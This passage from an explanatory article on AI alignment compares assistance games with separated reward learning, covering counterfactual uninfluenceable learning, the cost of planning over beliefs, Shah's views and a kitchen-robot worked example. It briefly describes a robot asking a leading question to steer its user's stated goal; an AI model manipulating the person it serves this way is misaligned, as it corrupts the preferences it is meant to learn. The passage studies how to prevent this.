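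Armstrong and colleagues also offer a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable without separating learning from acting. In the kitchen example, the designer might define Alice's goal as the answer she would have given to the neutral question, whatever the robot actually asks. The robot then gains nothing by asking the leading question.

### The cost of planning over beliefs

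The other main reason to separate learning from acting is that exact assistance is very hard to compute. On TalkRL, Shah explained that the optimal agent has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and update them all as it watches her. With 100 independent yes-or-no preferences, there are about 10^30 possible reward functions.

Planning adds to the difficulty. Suppose the robot has three actions, Alice has two possible reactions to each, and the job lasts ten steps. An interleaved plan has to specify an action for each of the 1,023 histories the robot might face, so there are 3^1023, or about 10^488, possible plans. Planning algorithms don't check them one by one, but they have to account for how each reaction would change the robot's belief. If the world is deterministic and the robot has stopped learning, a plan is just a list of ten actions. There are 59,049 such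 lists, and the robot can compare them using only its average reward.

This saving applies only to the acting phase. A reward learner still has to update its belief during the first phase, and choosing a good sequence of questions requires planning over beliefs.

Mathematical shortcuts make assistance easier to compute, but it remains hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that their game is exponentially easier to solve than the general problem of two cooperating players with private information, but warned that it could still be very challenging. According to Lazarski and Fisac, a later method brought another exponential improvement but was still too slow to run while the robot works. Lazarski and Fisac's own method is fast, but it applies only when one of Alice's moves can reveal her goal at no loss.

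A robot could also alternate between the two, with ten steps of reward learning, then ten of acting, and so on. Shah said on TalkRL that people often suggested this and that he and his colleagues had included it in their work to show why it fails. The two modules still don't communicate, so the acting module plans as though it will never learn anything more. With Alice at the office, the robot would start making the pie it thought she most likely wanted. If it guessed wrong, she would get the wrong pie unless the robot's turn to act happened to end before it added the fruit.

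Shah nevertheless thought that AI systems should integrate learning and acting, as the assistance paradigm suggests, instead of first working out human values and then optimising for them. He said he would keep pushing for this at DeepMind, but he didn't plan to do more technical work on it himself. Others could look for algorithms that optimise the mathematics directly, he said, but that seemed less valuable to him.

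His position is about what a system should aim for, so the difficulty of computing an exact solution doesn't refute it. But a designer building a system now needs to know how far short of that aim an approximate assistant will fall. A robot that watches first and then acts loses only the gap, if it plans well in each phase. In the ten-step kitchen job, the best interleaved robot earned 8.87 and the gap was 1.09, so an approximate assistant that earned less than 7.78 would do worse than a well-planned robot that watched first and then acted.

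Model errors and heavy computation also make each other harder to avoid. A robot that allows for 100 possible patterns of mistakes has 100 times as many hypotheses to track, but if it assumes a single pattern to save computation, a gesture can mislead it.
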